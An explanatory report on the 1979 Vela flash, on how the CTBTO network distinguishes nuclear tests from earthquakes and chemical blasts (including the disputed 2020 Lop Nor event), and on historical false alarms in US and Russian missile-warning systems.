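If the flash was a nuclear test, the mismatch needs a different explanation, which may be a change in background light. Sunlight reflected from the Earth and from parts of the satellite constantly reached the bhangmeters. The electronics normally cancelled it, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered a recording. After that, any change in the background as the satellite turned, once every 64 seconds, was added to the signal. At the time of Alert 747, the background was a few orders of magnitude brighter than the flash, so even a small change in it could matter.

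The effect usually became visible after 60 to 100 milliseconds. When a Vela satellite recorded a four-kiloton French test in July 1974, the readings from its two sensors also diverged after about 100 milliseconds. In tests of Vela 6911 after the alert, the background sometimes began to rise after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after 2. A rise that early would have distorted the second peak at 53 milliseconds. G. H. Mauth of Sandia proposed this explanation in 1980 and noted that the effect was usually larger in the more sensitive sensor.

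The panel thought background light was an unlikely cause, but its comparison with 12 earlier explosions had two weaknesses. The panel had cut off the curves of those explosions where the background effect began, so parts of their second pulses were missing. Also, from July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault on Vela 6911 erased everything after about 30 milliseconds, which the panel's report does not mention. Between the end of the fault and the alert, the satellite detected only one confirmed explosion, which was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. So nobody had a complete record from both sensors of any confirmed explosion since June 1972, and nobody could say how the ageing satellite would have recorded one in 1979.

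This undermines the claim that a real explosion could not have looked like Alert 747. It doesn't prove that the background was abnormal that night, because the evidence comes from later tests. Tests with lasers on board and on the ground had shown that the sensors themselves worked normally, but the laser pulses lasted only about a millisecond and could not reproduce a full nuclear flash.

The nuclear explanation also requires assuming that a lot of material surrounded the bomb, because the first peak came later than expected for a light device of this yield. In one computer model, a two-kiloton surface explosion matches the timing if this material weighs about 8,000 kilograms, which could mean the bomb was on a barge. But in another calculation, 100 tons of seawater around a one-kiloton device removed the first pulse altogether, and Wright and De Geer found no details of how a steel structure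 would affect the signal.

### Who thought it was a test

Most of the government specialists who studied the flash disagreed with the panel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a group of scientists sponsored by the CIA found in October 1979 that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Mauth at Sandia, Henry Horak at Los Alamos, Mission Research, the DIA analysts and the Naval Research Laboratory all judged an explosion likely. Burr and Cohen also favour the view that the flash was a nuclear test.

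These verdicts were not independent, since most relied heavily on the same two light curves. An intelligence study of December 1979 should not be counted among them, because it assumed a nuclear explosion from the start, as the National Security Council had requested. It mainly discussed whether South Africa, Israel or both had carried out the explosion. South Africa denied any knowledge of a test.

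Opinions also changed. Garwin wrote in October 1979 that he would bet two to one on an explosion, then joined the panel and signed its report. Carter moved the other way. On 27 February 1980, after the panel's preliminary findings, he wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had conducted a test. The Wilson Center's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* suggests that Carter may have relied on early results from the Naval Research Laboratory.

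Politics made the panel's conclusion look suspicious. Confirmation of an Israeli test could have forced Carter to consider sanctions six months after he had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. The State Department memorandum *Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980) recorded that Jack Varona of the DIA called the panel's report a whitewash. The administration had a motive to welcome a non-nuclear explanation, but that motive isn't evidence of what caused the second pulse.

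### The search for other evidence

AFTAC sent aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and the CIA had people gather leaves in nearby countries. Other teams went through existing records from satellites, observatories and military listening posts. Many of these searches found nothing or gave ambiguous results.

| Evidence sought | Result | Difficulty in interpreting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrared from two warning satellites | No confirmation | Cloud could have hidden the heat |
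| Radioactive debris in the air | None found | A small explosion makes little debris, and rain may remove it near the site |
| Fallout in New Zealand rainwater | Reported, then withdrawn as a false alarm | The data were too weak |
| Seismic records | No confirmation | An explosion above water sends little energy into the ground |
| Disturbance in the upper atmosphere, seen from Arecibo in Puerto Rico | Found, with an unusual northward motion | The Naval Research Laboratory rejected a connection |
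| Sudden auroral light over a Japanese base in Antarctica | Seen seconds after the flash | It could also have a natural cause |

A failed search counts against a test only to the extent that the search was likely to detect one. Several of these searches could easily have missed a small explosion under cloud in a remote ocean. The positive results also need caution. The DIA put the chance of an Arecibo-type coincidence at no more than 2%. But if investigators search 20 unrelated data sets, each with a 2% chance of an accidental match, they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one.

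The sound evidence is potentially much stronger. Sound can travel thousands of kilometres through a layer of the ocean that acts as a channel. At 02:43, 110 minutes after the flash, three underwater microphones near Ascension Island picked up a sharp pulse. The Naval Research Laboratory inferred from the pulse's spread that it had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres a second, it would have started at about 00:52, close to the time of the flash. An error of 1,000 kilometres in the path would shift that starting time by 11 minutes.

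The laboratory placed the source near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. The islands lie south-east of Ascension, but the sound came from the south-south-west. In their 2018 companion study, Wright and De Geer explain the sound as an echo from an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. The direct sound would have been weaker because undersea mountains lay in its path.

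The panel and the laboratory described the sound so differently that they may have been discussing different stations or arrivals. The panel reported signals only a few decibels above the noise, and 176 signals above background in 156 hours. The laboratory reported a signal 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 times the noise's power, and found no other with the same characteristics in the 30 days before or after.

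The difference greatly changes the odds of a coincidence. Sound takes about 54 minutes to cross the 3,000-mile area in the satellite's view, so without a known location for the flash, a signal arriving at any time in a window of roughly that length could seem to match it. At the panel's rate, the chance of at least one random signal in that window is over 60%. If a comparable signal occurs only once in 60 days, the chance is about 0.06%. However, the laboratory may have made its signal look rarer than it was, because one of its criteria was a strength above 22 decibels, just below the signal's own 25.

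Another difficulty is that the pulse was stronger than one from a French explosion of 35 to 40 kilotons at a similar distance. Wright and De Geer suggest that the French bomb exploded several hundred metres up, while this one was at or near the surface and passed more energy into the water. They also admit that the French atolls are an imperfect comparison, because the sea between the Prince Edward Islands is 50 to 200 metres deep, whereas the laboratory had inferred a depth of 10 to 20 metres.

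The other positive evidence comes from sheep thyroid glands. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee regularly tested glands from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for iodine-131, a radioactive product of nuclear fission with a half-life of eight days. At first he thought the samples from October and November 1979 contained none, but when he measured them again in February 1980, a faint signal in the original readings had disappeared, as it would have if it came from iodine-131. Weather analysis showed that a cloud from the Prince Edward Islands could have reached south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on the pastures.

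Van Middlesworth first put the Australian iodine signal at six standard deviations above background, while a reviewer at the Naval Research Laboratory put it at five and a Department of Energy scientist put it at one. In February 1981 they agreed on 3.1. Background noise alone would produce an excess that large about once in a thousand measurements, so iodine was probably present. Its source is less certain. Van Middlesworth had also found low levels of iodine in Welsh sheep in 1978 and 1979, and had looked for a medical or reactor source there. Wright and De Geer examined civilian sources for the Australian iodine and found none realistic, but they found no other radioactive traces in the southern hemisphere to support the iodine finding.

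The sound and the iodine together make a test more likely than the light curves alone do, and Wright and De Geer call the combined evidence a strong indicator of a nuclear test. The most important document for checking this is the Naval Research Laboratory's 300-page report on the sound. It was still classified when *Remote detection of nuclear activities* (Science & Global Security, 2018) called for the release of all records and a joint international review. It would also help to know whether Vela 6911 recorded China's atmospheric test of October 1980 and, if so, whether its two sensors disagreed again.

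An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so almost none of this evidence could have helped a command centre decide in time whether the flash was part of an attack. The sound took 110 minutes to reach Ascension, the first sheep sample dates from a month later, and the panel took until May to finish. In those 30 minutes, officers could have had at most the two light curves and the lack of reports from the other satellites.

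## How do ground stations tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a chemical blast?

Most of the evidence that investigators gathered after the 1979 flash came from instruments that served other purposes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a permanent worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System (IMS), and an International Data Centre in Vienna to process its data. The treaty isn't in force because nine countries that must ratify it haven't done so. But its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the network and passes the results to governments.

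### Four kinds of station

The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. More than half of the stations (170, according to NTI's *Nuclear Testing*) will be seismic, because ground shaking is the main sign of an underground test.

| Technology | Planned stations | What they record | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Waves through rock | Chemical and nuclear explosions look alike |
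| Underwater sound | 11 | Sound waves in the sea | Same weakness |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air | Doesn't identify the source |
| Radioactive traces | 80 | Particles and, at some stations, xenon gas | Depends on leaks and wind, and takes days |

The primary seismic stations find events, and the auxiliary ones help locate and measure them. The underwater-sound network has six stations with microphones in the sea and five with seismometers on land, which pick up the shaking when sound waves hit the coast.

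By February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, or 91%. Alaska Native News reports that an infrasound station at Palmer in Antarctica was certified on 5 October. A certified station has met its specifications, but it can still break down. The rules require each station to be online at least 98% of the time, but the underwater-sound network did not reach full coverage until July 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

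The network has no light sensors like those on US satellites. It also has no sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, because of the lightning problem that Ashkenazy and colleagues describe.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

North Korea's nuclear test of 3 September 2017 was easy to detect. *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), from the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR, gives a magnitude of 5.8 and an estimated yield of 120 kilotons. The seismic waves took about 11 minutes to reach NORSAR's station, 7,360 kilometres away.

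At each station, a program compares the average strength of the signal over a short window, typically about a second, with the average over a much longer one:

R = short-term average / long-term average

The program registers a detection when R passes a threshold. Kitov (2026) points out in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this method works for signals of any shape, but therefore ignores most of the information in them. Many stations are arrays of several seismometers. If a computer adds their signals with the right delays, a wave from one direction reinforces itself while the noise partly cancels. This improves the ratio of signal to noise by at most the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 seismometers can at best detect a wave about a quarter as strong as the weakest one that a single instrument could detect.

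In Vienna, another program searches for a place and time of origin that would explain the detections at several stations, and groups those that match into an event. It does this three times as more data come in, normally producing lists about two, six and twelve hours after an event. Even the first list comes too late to help a commander judge a missile warning. Analysts correct or delete events on the third list and search for any it missed. Their Reviewed Event Bulletin currently takes around ten days, but the goal is two days once the treaty is in force.

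The analysts change much of the automatic list. Arora, Russell and colleagues (2011), in *Global Seismic Monitoring*, reported that about half of the events on the list were spurious and that it missed about a third of the real ones. More recently, Kitov reported that about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin began on the third list. If that figure and the 2011 estimate of spurious events both held, analysts would discard 50 of every 100 automatic events and add about 33 of their own.

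The reviewed bulletin is also incomplete. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 in and around north-western China, in a region that includes the Lop Nor test site. Small earthquakes should greatly outnumber large ones, but below magnitude 4.0 the count falls short of the expected trend, and the shortfall grows as magnitude decreases. An event normally enters the bulletin only if at least three primary stations detect it, and many small events are detected by fewer.

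The centre screens out events that are clearly natural, but it doesn't declare that any event was a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that judgement to governments.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An event tens of kilometres underground is an earthquake, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. But many earthquakes are shallow, and the estimated depth of a small event is often very uncertain. For an event north-west of Lop Nor on 22 June 2020, the reviewed bulletin gives a depth of 0 kilometres, while the US Geological Survey gives 10 kilometres for what is almost certainly the same event. Both are probably default values used when the data can't determine the depth.

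Another test compares two magnitudes. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb, from waves that travel through the Earth's interior with a period of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from waves that travel along the surface with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion is brief and starts in a small volume, while an earthquake with the same mb usually breaks a larger area of rock over a longer time, which produces much stronger surface waves. Each unit of magnitude is a factor of ten in amplitude, so an event with an Ms one unit lower has surface waves ten times weaker.

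In October 1993, China tested a nuclear bomb at Lop Nor three days after a large earthquake in the same province, which allowed a good comparison. In *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October 1993*, Fyen and Ringdal (1993) compared the explosion with a nearby earthquake of similar body-wave magnitude (mb) and found very different surface waves.

Small events often produce surface waves too weak to measure, so seismologists compare P waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel, with S waves, in which it moves sideways. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly P waves, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong S waves. The comparison isn't perfect, because cracks around an explosion and layers in the rock create some S waves too. An earthquake also sends out more P or S energy in some directions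 than in others, so a single station may record a ratio that resembles an explosion's. Averaging over stations in different directions reduces this risk.

A larger event near Lop Nor on 27 February 2022, with an mb of 4.8, provided more data. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the event's waves at stations across central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

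None of these tests can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Mines usually fire their charges in a sequence with small delays, which can leave a recognisable pattern, but a single large chemical charge shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear explosion. Very large size is strong evidence that an explosion was nuclear, since few people could assemble and fire 100,000 tonnes of chemical explosive underground, but an explosion of a few tonnes or a few hundred tonnes could be either kind.

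### Proof that an explosion was nuclear

Fission produces radioactive isotopes that a chemical explosion can't make. After an underground test, the most useful are isotopes of xenon, a gas that doesn't react with rock and can seep out through cracks. Medical isotope factories and nuclear reactors also release radioactive xenon, so analysts look at the proportions of the different isotopes and use weather models to trace the air back to its source.

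Radioactive traces of an explosion may reach the stations late or not at all. The stations found none after North Korea's 2009 test, although its seismic signal was clear. In 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon consistent with a North Korean test, but 55 days after the explosion. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so only about 2% is left after a month.

Neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, might one day offer another way to tell nuclear explosions from chemical ones. A fission explosion emits an intense burst of them, according to *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026). The paper considers using detectors to show that an experiment at a former test site involved no fission explosion. A country could use this method to show that its blasts were only chemical.

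### What better software adds

Kitov's method, waveform cross-correlation, uses more of the signal than the standard detector does. It takes the recorded waves of a known event as a template and searches the data for similar shapes, which can reveal signals hidden in noise. Kitov writes that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. In earlier trials, analysts who reviewed the method's results listed 50% to 70% more events than the official bulletin did.

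The method needs a template from an earlier event close to the new one. At regional distances, the two must lie within several kilometres of each other, or their paths to the station will differ too much for the waves to match. The method therefore works best at places with a long record of events and worst where there have been none. Aftershocks of a large earthquake also make matching harder, because they fill the background with waves that look much like the template.

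NET-VISA, which Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) describe in *NET-VISA*, improves the step that groups detections into events. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first factor on the right reflects where and how often events occur. The second reflects how likely each station is to detect a given event, how long the waves take to arrive and how often noise causes a false detection. The program then looks for the set of events with the highest probability. One advantage of this method is that a missing detection counts as evidence. If a nearby station would detect a proposed event 90% of the time but recorded nothing, the program multiplies the second factor by 0.1.

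NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the centre's existing program when both used the same station detections, and it found some real events that the analysts had missed. The data centre later gave its analysts NET-VISA's results as an extra source of candidate events. In early tests, both programs found a smaller share of events between magnitudes 2 and 3 than of those above 4. NET-VISA is also at a disadvantage in regions with few past earthquakes, because its location term relies largely on past seismicity and gives an explosion there a low starting probability, though never zero.

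Other programs try to identify the type of event. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019), in *Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination*, trained neural networks on five years of earthquakes and blasts in Utah. The networks agreed with the analysts' labels more than 98% of the time, and about 70% of the disagreements were due to mistakes in the labels. The networks did very well, but on local events in a well-monitored region, and the blasts were not nuclear tests, so they may do less well at a nuclear test site such as Lop Nor. Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning With Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, found that a network coped better with new regions if it also received physical measurements, including the ratio of P to S waves. A network trained only on waveforms may partly learn the local geology, which would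 be less useful in other regions.

Detectors that are accurate under good conditions can also miss explosions when signals overlap. Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos reported in 2025 that a sensitive detector could find a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake within about 250 kilometres and 100 seconds of the explosion masked its signal.

### Beirut, 4 August 2020

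People could identify the explosion in the port of Beirut as chemical without analysing seismograms, because a large blast in a city leaves many other kinds of evidence. The white dome of cloud, which led some people on social media to call the explosion nuclear, was water vapour that condensed in the low pressure behind the blast wave and soon disappeared. The reddish-brown smoke was typical of nitrogen dioxide from ammonium nitrate, and the authorities knew that about 2,750 tonnes of that chemical had been in a warehouse at the port. A nuclear explosion of similar power would also have produced a blinding flash, burns at a distance and radioactive contamination, none of which occurred in Beirut.

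Estimating the yield took more work. Rigby and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage from social media*, used 16 videos to time the blast wave's arrival at 38 places. A more powerful explosion drives a faster blast wave, so the arrival times indicate the energy. Their best estimate was 0.50 kilotons of TNT, with a reasonable upper limit of 1.12. Pilger and colleagues (2021), in *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using open access waveform and remote sensing data*, combined seismic waves, underwater sound, infrasound and satellite radar, and got a much wider range of 0.13 to 2 kilotons.

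The seismic signal alone would have been misleading without information about where the explosion took place. For an underground explosion in close contact with hard rock, a common formula is

mb ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ W

where W is the yield in kilotons. The US Geological Survey gave Beirut a magnitude of 3.3. If the formula applied, the yield would have been about 29 tonnes, roughly a seventeenth of the best estimate from the videos. The explosion was at the surface, so most of its energy went into the air. Anyone who wants to hide an underground test can exploit a similar effect.

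### Lop Nor, 22 June 2020

Six weeks before the Beirut explosion, at 09:18 Greenwich time, a station in eastern Kazakhstan recorded two small tremors, 12 seconds apart, from the direction of Lop Nor. They attracted little public attention until 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on the day of the tremors. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves.

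In a speech on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added the time and a magnitude of 2.75. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he said the signal fitted neither an earthquake nor mine blasts. He claimed that the explosion had involved a nuclear chain reaction. But according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he wouldn't give the yield or say whether the United States had other intelligence supporting the claim. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted on the day of the speech that no other government had confirmed the allegation.

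On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes by saying that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February it confirmed the two tremors. The statements are compatible because detecting a tremor is much easier than identifying its cause. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The CTBTO said that both tremors were far below that level and that their cause could not be determined with confidence from this data alone. Some of the press missed this distinction, including EFE, whose headline *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* described the "seismic events" as confirmed detonations.

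NORSAR examined the signal independently and found strong P waves compared with the S waves, which favours an explosion. But it cautioned that an earthquake can look similar at a single station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Earthquakes radiate seismic waves unevenly, and averaging out that unevenness requires more than one station. Yeaw's near-certainty that this was an explosion therefore goes well beyond the public seismic evidence.

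The location is uncertain for the same reason. A single array can estimate a wave's direction from its arrival times across the instruments, and the distance to its source from the gap between the P and S waves. At 720 kilometres, Yeaw's figure for the distance to the test site, an error of three degrees in direction moves the estimated source by 38 kilometres. The CTBTO's approximate positions for the two tremors are about 59 kilometres apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. *Can it Be An Earthquake?* (Stone, 2026) notes that two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. If the second tremor was a collapse, it happened at the site of the explosion, and the 59 kilometres must be measurement error.

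Other searches have also been inconclusive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that the satellite images didn't settle the question. Kitov reprocessed three days of IMS data for the region with 76 templates and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. The reviewed bulletin had only one, the 10:38 event, whose depth is very uncertain, and Kitov considers it too strong to be the alleged test. He attributes the pattern of detections to mining and other industry because most of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time. No analyst had reviewed them. Kitov doesn't analyse the 09:18 signal, and his templates probably don't include a nuclear explosion, because his regional catalogue begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test.

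JIIA reports that NORSAR put the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, presumably for an explosion in close contact with rock. The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75. The true yield could have been far larger if the explosion took place in a cavity. The air in a big cavity spreads the pressure over the walls, so the rock flexes instead of crushing and less energy goes into seismic waves. According to Liang's summary of a 2012 US National Academies report, the largest recorded reduction is 70-fold, for a cavity in salt, and the expected reduction for a cavity in rock is 20- to 40-fold. Kitov gives a 5- to 10-fold reduction for long cavities such as tunnels.

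| Setting of the explosion | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if the signal looks like 3 to 15 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close contact with rock | None | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 210 to 1,050 tonnes |

China did its known underground tests at Lop Nor in granite and other rock, so the salt figure probably doesn't apply. A test of a few hundred tonnes is still possible, but it would have required a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. In hard rock, radioactive gas might also escape through cracks and reveal the test.

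Even if the event were proven to be an explosion, it would not necessarily be nuclear. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of decoupled tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). The United States and China also both have active programmes at their old test sites. The public case against China contains no radioactive evidence, so the claim that any explosion was nuclear depends on intelligence that outsiders can't examine, if it exists. Seismologist Lori Dengler, writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guesses that AI is one reason the event resurfaced after almost six years, but Yeaw said only that he had looked at additional data.

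An inspection on the ground could look for radioactive gas, a cavity or signs of drilling. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised one in Namibia in late 2026. The treaty allows real inspections only after it enters into force. An inspection at Lop Nor would also now be too late to detect short-lived gases such as argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, and more than 60 half-lives have passed since June 2020.

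## What has made warning systems report attacks that were not happening?

Officers who receive a missile warning have only minutes to assess it. Between 1960 and 1995, warning systems in the United States and Russia gave them several false alarms. The American cases are the best documented, because Congress investigated some of them and the government has released many of its records. The errors arose at different points between the sensor and the command post. Sometimes a sensor detected a real object and the computer misidentified it. In other cases the sensors worked normally, and the false alarm came from a communications line, a software test or a machine that prepared messages.

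### Real objects mistaken for missiles

The BMEWS radar station at Thule in Greenland began limited operations on 1 October 1960, and four days later it reported the rising Moon as a missile attack. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Defense Command study by Ray, records that NORAD's command post received a level-five alarm, the highest level at the time.

Each of Thule's search radars scanned the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile rising from the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer could use these two detections to calculate its path and predict where it would land. The Moon also passed through both fans, but it took about 20 minutes to get from one to the other, far longer than a missile would have taken.

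The Moon's distance should also have distinguished it from a missile. An echo from the limit of the radar's range, 2,500 nautical miles, returns in about 0.03 seconds, while an echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. The radar had probably sent dozens more pulses by then, and the computer probably matched the Moon's echo to a recent pulse, which would make the Moon appear to be within missile range.

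The NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impacts. Ray doesn't say how long the alarm lasted, though the Moon must have returned echoes for at least 20 minutes. Engineers then blocked the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer. In 1957 the Air Force had required a system that would reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the Moon. Thule also had no tracking radar yet, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had postponed it to save money.

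Popular accounts make the alarm more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes signals of a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, though the percentage may be what level five stood for. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles, but Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report in The Washington Star, mentions only one. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* repeats a version in which aircraft scrambled and crews fuelled missiles. It calls the radar White Alice, which was the name of a communications network in Alaska. Ray mentions none of these details, and the computer predicted no impacts, which is hard to reconcile with a report of dozens of approaching missiles.

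More false alarms followed at Thule. Passing vehicles and the signal generators used for maintenance caused electrical interference, which appeared in only one of the two radar fans. The Air Force fitted the vehicles with suppression kits and confined the generators to screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans. They caused alarms at Thule and at Clear, Alaska, until engineers modified both stations in July 1961.

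An object in orbit caused another false report on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a rocket body that was about to fall back to Earth. The system reported a missile launch and a predicted impact. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, to report a missile launched from a submarine off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made Odom wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

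A sensor can identify a missile correctly and still cause a false alarm. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the "fan" of possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Early in a flight, the computer can predict only a broad area, because small differences in speed and direction lead to very different landing points.

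Soviet and Russian systems also produced false alarms from real signals. In 1983 a satellite apparently registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket from Norway and identified it as a possible attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

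According to the usual account, the rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and the alarm ended after some minutes, when it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russia has published no inquiry that outsiders could use to check this account, so it is unclear exactly what Yeltsin did or what changed afterwards. If the usual account is right, a better radar would still have detected the rocket, and the crews would still have lacked the notice that explained it.

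### Silence from the radar stations

In late 1961, SAC briefly had to consider whether an attack had destroyed the BMEWS stations. At about five in the morning, lights on a signal board at SAC's headquarters near Omaha showed a problem with BMEWS. According to Fryklund, officers then tried to reach Air Defense Command's headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too.

General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the alert bombers to the runways with their hydrogen bombs on board. After just over four minutes, SAC regained contact and learned that the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed. It let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution. Half of its bomber force was ready for take-off 12½ minutes after Power's order, but no bombers took off.

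The backup lines all ran together at one point, and the fault occurred there. Ray's description of the network suggests why the failure was so misleading. Thule had two separate routes to Colorado Springs, one starting with a submarine cable to Newfoundland and the other with a radio link to Baffin Island. But SAC's display received the radar data from NORAD's computers in Colorado Springs, so a single break between there and Omaha could cut SAC off from both the radars and the headquarters that could confirm the radars were still standing. After the 1961 alarm, engineers separated SAC's lines so that they no longer met at any point. The Bomb Alarm System had a similar weakness at its relay stations in the blackout of 1965.

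Later lists of nuclear mishaps usually date the incident to 24 November and attribute it to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Fryklund dates it only to "late last fall" and writes that officials would not disclose the exact cause. He relied on officials who wanted to show that the safeguards had worked, so his account is weaker evidence than the later congressional investigations.

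### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane meant to serve as the president's airborne command post took off without him.

The reported attack was a test scenario. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The scenario imitated a real attack, so staff could not immediately tell from the display that it was false. The error became clear because no sensor had detected a launch. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had considered a false alarm very likely almost from the start.

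NORAD was testing software on its main warning computers, the 427M system, and simulated data somehow reached the live display. The U.S. Space Force describes a simulation of a third world war that was supposed to use an offline backup system. In the popular version, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

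NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, could not establish exactly how the data had crossed over. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980) wrote that tests had not reproduced the fault in the machine that generated the messages, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. He also wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

His letter was dated 14 March 1980, but test data had already entered the system as real on 5 and 6 March, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). In the first case, a radar computer in California treated a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, where staff recognised the error at once. These faults differed from the one in November but had the same underlying cause, testing on equipment connected to the live warning system.

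NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the cost of the test facility that followed at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The facility reproduced the functions of the main system at another site, so programmers could run simulated attacks that could not reach the live screens. It began limited work in September 1980, after NORAD's next series of false alarms.

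### The chip that wrote twos

NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. This helped with the problem of 1961, because a post that stopped receiving the messages would know that its line had failed. But the messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would appear, so a fault that changed a zero to another digit would turn a line check into a report of an attack.

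This happened on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. It happened again on 3 June, starting at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The table combines two accounts. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980) is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the report of two senators who investigated the alarms.

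| Time after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC: 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but sent bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC: 2,020 missiles, supposedly from BMEWS | Crews stayed in their aircraft with the engines off |
| 12 minutes and after | Pentagon: 200 missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had already landed | The duty officer called conferences to assess the warning |
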